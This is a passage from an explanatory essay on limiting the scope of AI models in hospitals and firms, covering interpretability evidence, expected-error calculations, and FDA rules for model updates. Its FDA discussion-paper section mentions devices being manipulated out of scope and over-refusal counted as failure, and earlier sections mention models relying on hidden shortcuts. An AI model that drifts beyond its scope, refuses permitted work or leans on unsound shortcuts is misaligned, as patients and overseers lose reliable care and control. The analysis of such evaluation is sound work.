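If the hospital permitted only the first kind of question, it couldn't define the limit as "patients with preeclampsia", because the diagnosis is what the doctor wants help with. It would need a limit that staff can check beforehand, such as pregnant patients with high blood pressure. That group includes women with other conditions, and the graph is not evidence that the model handles those well.

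Lindsey and colleagues call the preeclampsia example a single, brief case study with textbook symptoms. They warn against concluding from it that interpretability tools are advanced enough for people to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert. They also found that the model seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. A hospital using a newer model would also need new graphs.

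### The cost of excluding unexplained systems

A strict limit based on method would bar accurate models that nobody can yet explain. If only a quarter of medical questions yielded a clear graph, as with the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, a hospital that required one could not use the model for the other three quarters, including many questions it answers well. Patients would lose a proven benefit because of a gap in the research, so London's defense of accuracy applies here.

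A calculation shows when the exclusion is worth it. Suppose doctors working alone miss 20% of cases of a dangerous condition, and doctors using a well-tested model miss 10%. Let *h* be the chance that the model relies on a shortcut that would raise the rate to 40% among this hospital's patients. The expected rate with the model is

(1 − *h*) × 10% + *h* × 40% = 10% + 30% × *h*

With the model, doctors would miss less than 20% of cases, the rate without it, as long as *h* is less than a third. If *h* is 10%, out of 1,000 patients with the condition, they would miss an average of 130 with the model and 200 without it. Barring the model for lack of an explanation would therefore mean an average of 70 more missed cases.

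Monitoring makes the case for exclusion even weaker. Suppose the hospital would discover the shortcut after 100 of the 1,000 patients and stop using the model. Even with the shortcut, the doctors would miss 40 + 180 = 220 cases instead of 400, and the model would be worth using unless *h* were above 83%. But this assumes that the hospital soon learns which cases its doctors missed, and with a slow-growing cancer that could take years.

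Mechanistic evidence is useful here because it can change the estimate of *h*. If researchers found that a model's diagnosis depends heavily on which scanner took the image, the estimate might rise enough to justify a ban. An unclear graph should change the estimate much less. A strict limit is easiest to defend where mistakes are very harmful, the hospital can't test enough realistic cases, and it would learn of errors too late to prevent many more.

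Industry groups worry about the harms of excessive caution. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns regulators that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" risks delaying patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers, among others. Its comments don't concern limits based on a model's method, but such limits could cause the same kind of delay.

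A deployer can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the model a smaller job. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a device that American regulators cleared in December 2025, as having "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". Nobody then has to explain how a language model would make the protocol's decisions. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so UpDoc may be cleared but not yet on sale, or the two sources may use different criteria.

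### Keeping a limit valid after an update

A new version of the model can make a scope limit too loose or too strict. Before the new version goes live, the deployer should recheck the findings that justified letting the model do something. It can leave the findings that justified a restriction until it wants to lift that restriction, because an outdated restriction may waste time but doesn't introduce new errors.

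The firm would first check that the new version still correctly reads timesheets with one line per client. If the firm permitted Dutch timesheets only because of the model's method, it should also have someone repeat the interventions on the new version or test that version directly on Dutch timesheets. The firm needn't recheck the failure on clients with two projects while a person handles those, and the code that counts the lines hasn't changed.

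In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has formal rules for such updates to medical software that counts as a device. A manufacturer generally needs new authorization for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead have FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and checking them, and their likely effects.

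According to the 2024 text, manufacturers should choose performance measures and acceptance criteria in advance, then compare the updated device with both the original and the latest version. If an update fails to meet the criteria, they should record the failure and not release the update. One of the FDA's examples is software that warns hospital staff when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as its ability to detect real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original's.

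These requests are for evidence of performance, not of internal method. FDA comes closest to asking about method in two smaller requirements. Manufacturers should justify any change to a network's architecture, and they may repeat a failed test only if a root-cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. They could use mechanistic evidence for either purpose, but they don't have to. FDA also asks which high-risk groups and challenging cases manufacturers will test, and knowing the model's method could help them choose.

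A change control plan mainly lets a manufacturer improve a device within its existing scope. Changes must stay within the device's intended use, and FDA believes that most changes to the conditions or patients a device is for would be difficult to assess in advance. Manufacturers will therefore usually need new authorization to widen a device's scope. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan can face enforcement.

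FDA may ask for different evidence about generative AI. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not set policy. The paper suggests assessing devices somewhat as doctors are assessed, with benchmark tests followed by checks in more realistic clinical settings. According to Innolitics, one of the ten benchmark areas is whether a device stays within its scope when a user tries to manipulate it or a long conversation drifts. Refusing too much also counts as a failure. Such a benchmark still tests behavior, but it covers the risk that the device will not stay within its limits, which evidence about the permitted task would miss.

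Many of these devices will use a language model from another company, which may update the model without the device maker's involvement. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA would still expect the device maker to evaluate the finished device, and that it asked for comments on using contracts and technical controls to detect and respond to such updates. FDA also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models for device makers to cite. Innolitics says that FDA would keep these files confidential, and that they could cover a model's architecture, its known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Developers could add mechanistic findings, which would give regulators evidence that a hospital using a closed model can't obtain. However, the paper acknowledges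 that developers have limited incentive to disclose such information.

Innolitics, which sells this kind of work, has proposed rerunning a fixed performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. The consultancy could run such a test cheaply, and knowing the model's method would help it choose the test cases. A model that searches for the client's name is most likely to make a mistake when two clients have similar names. Suppose one timesheet in ten lists such a pair, and an update makes the model misread 5% of those and no others. A saved set of 100 ordinary timesheets, all of which the old version read correctly, would contain about ten with similar names, so it would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of revealing the change. If all 100 had similar names, the chance would be more than 99%.
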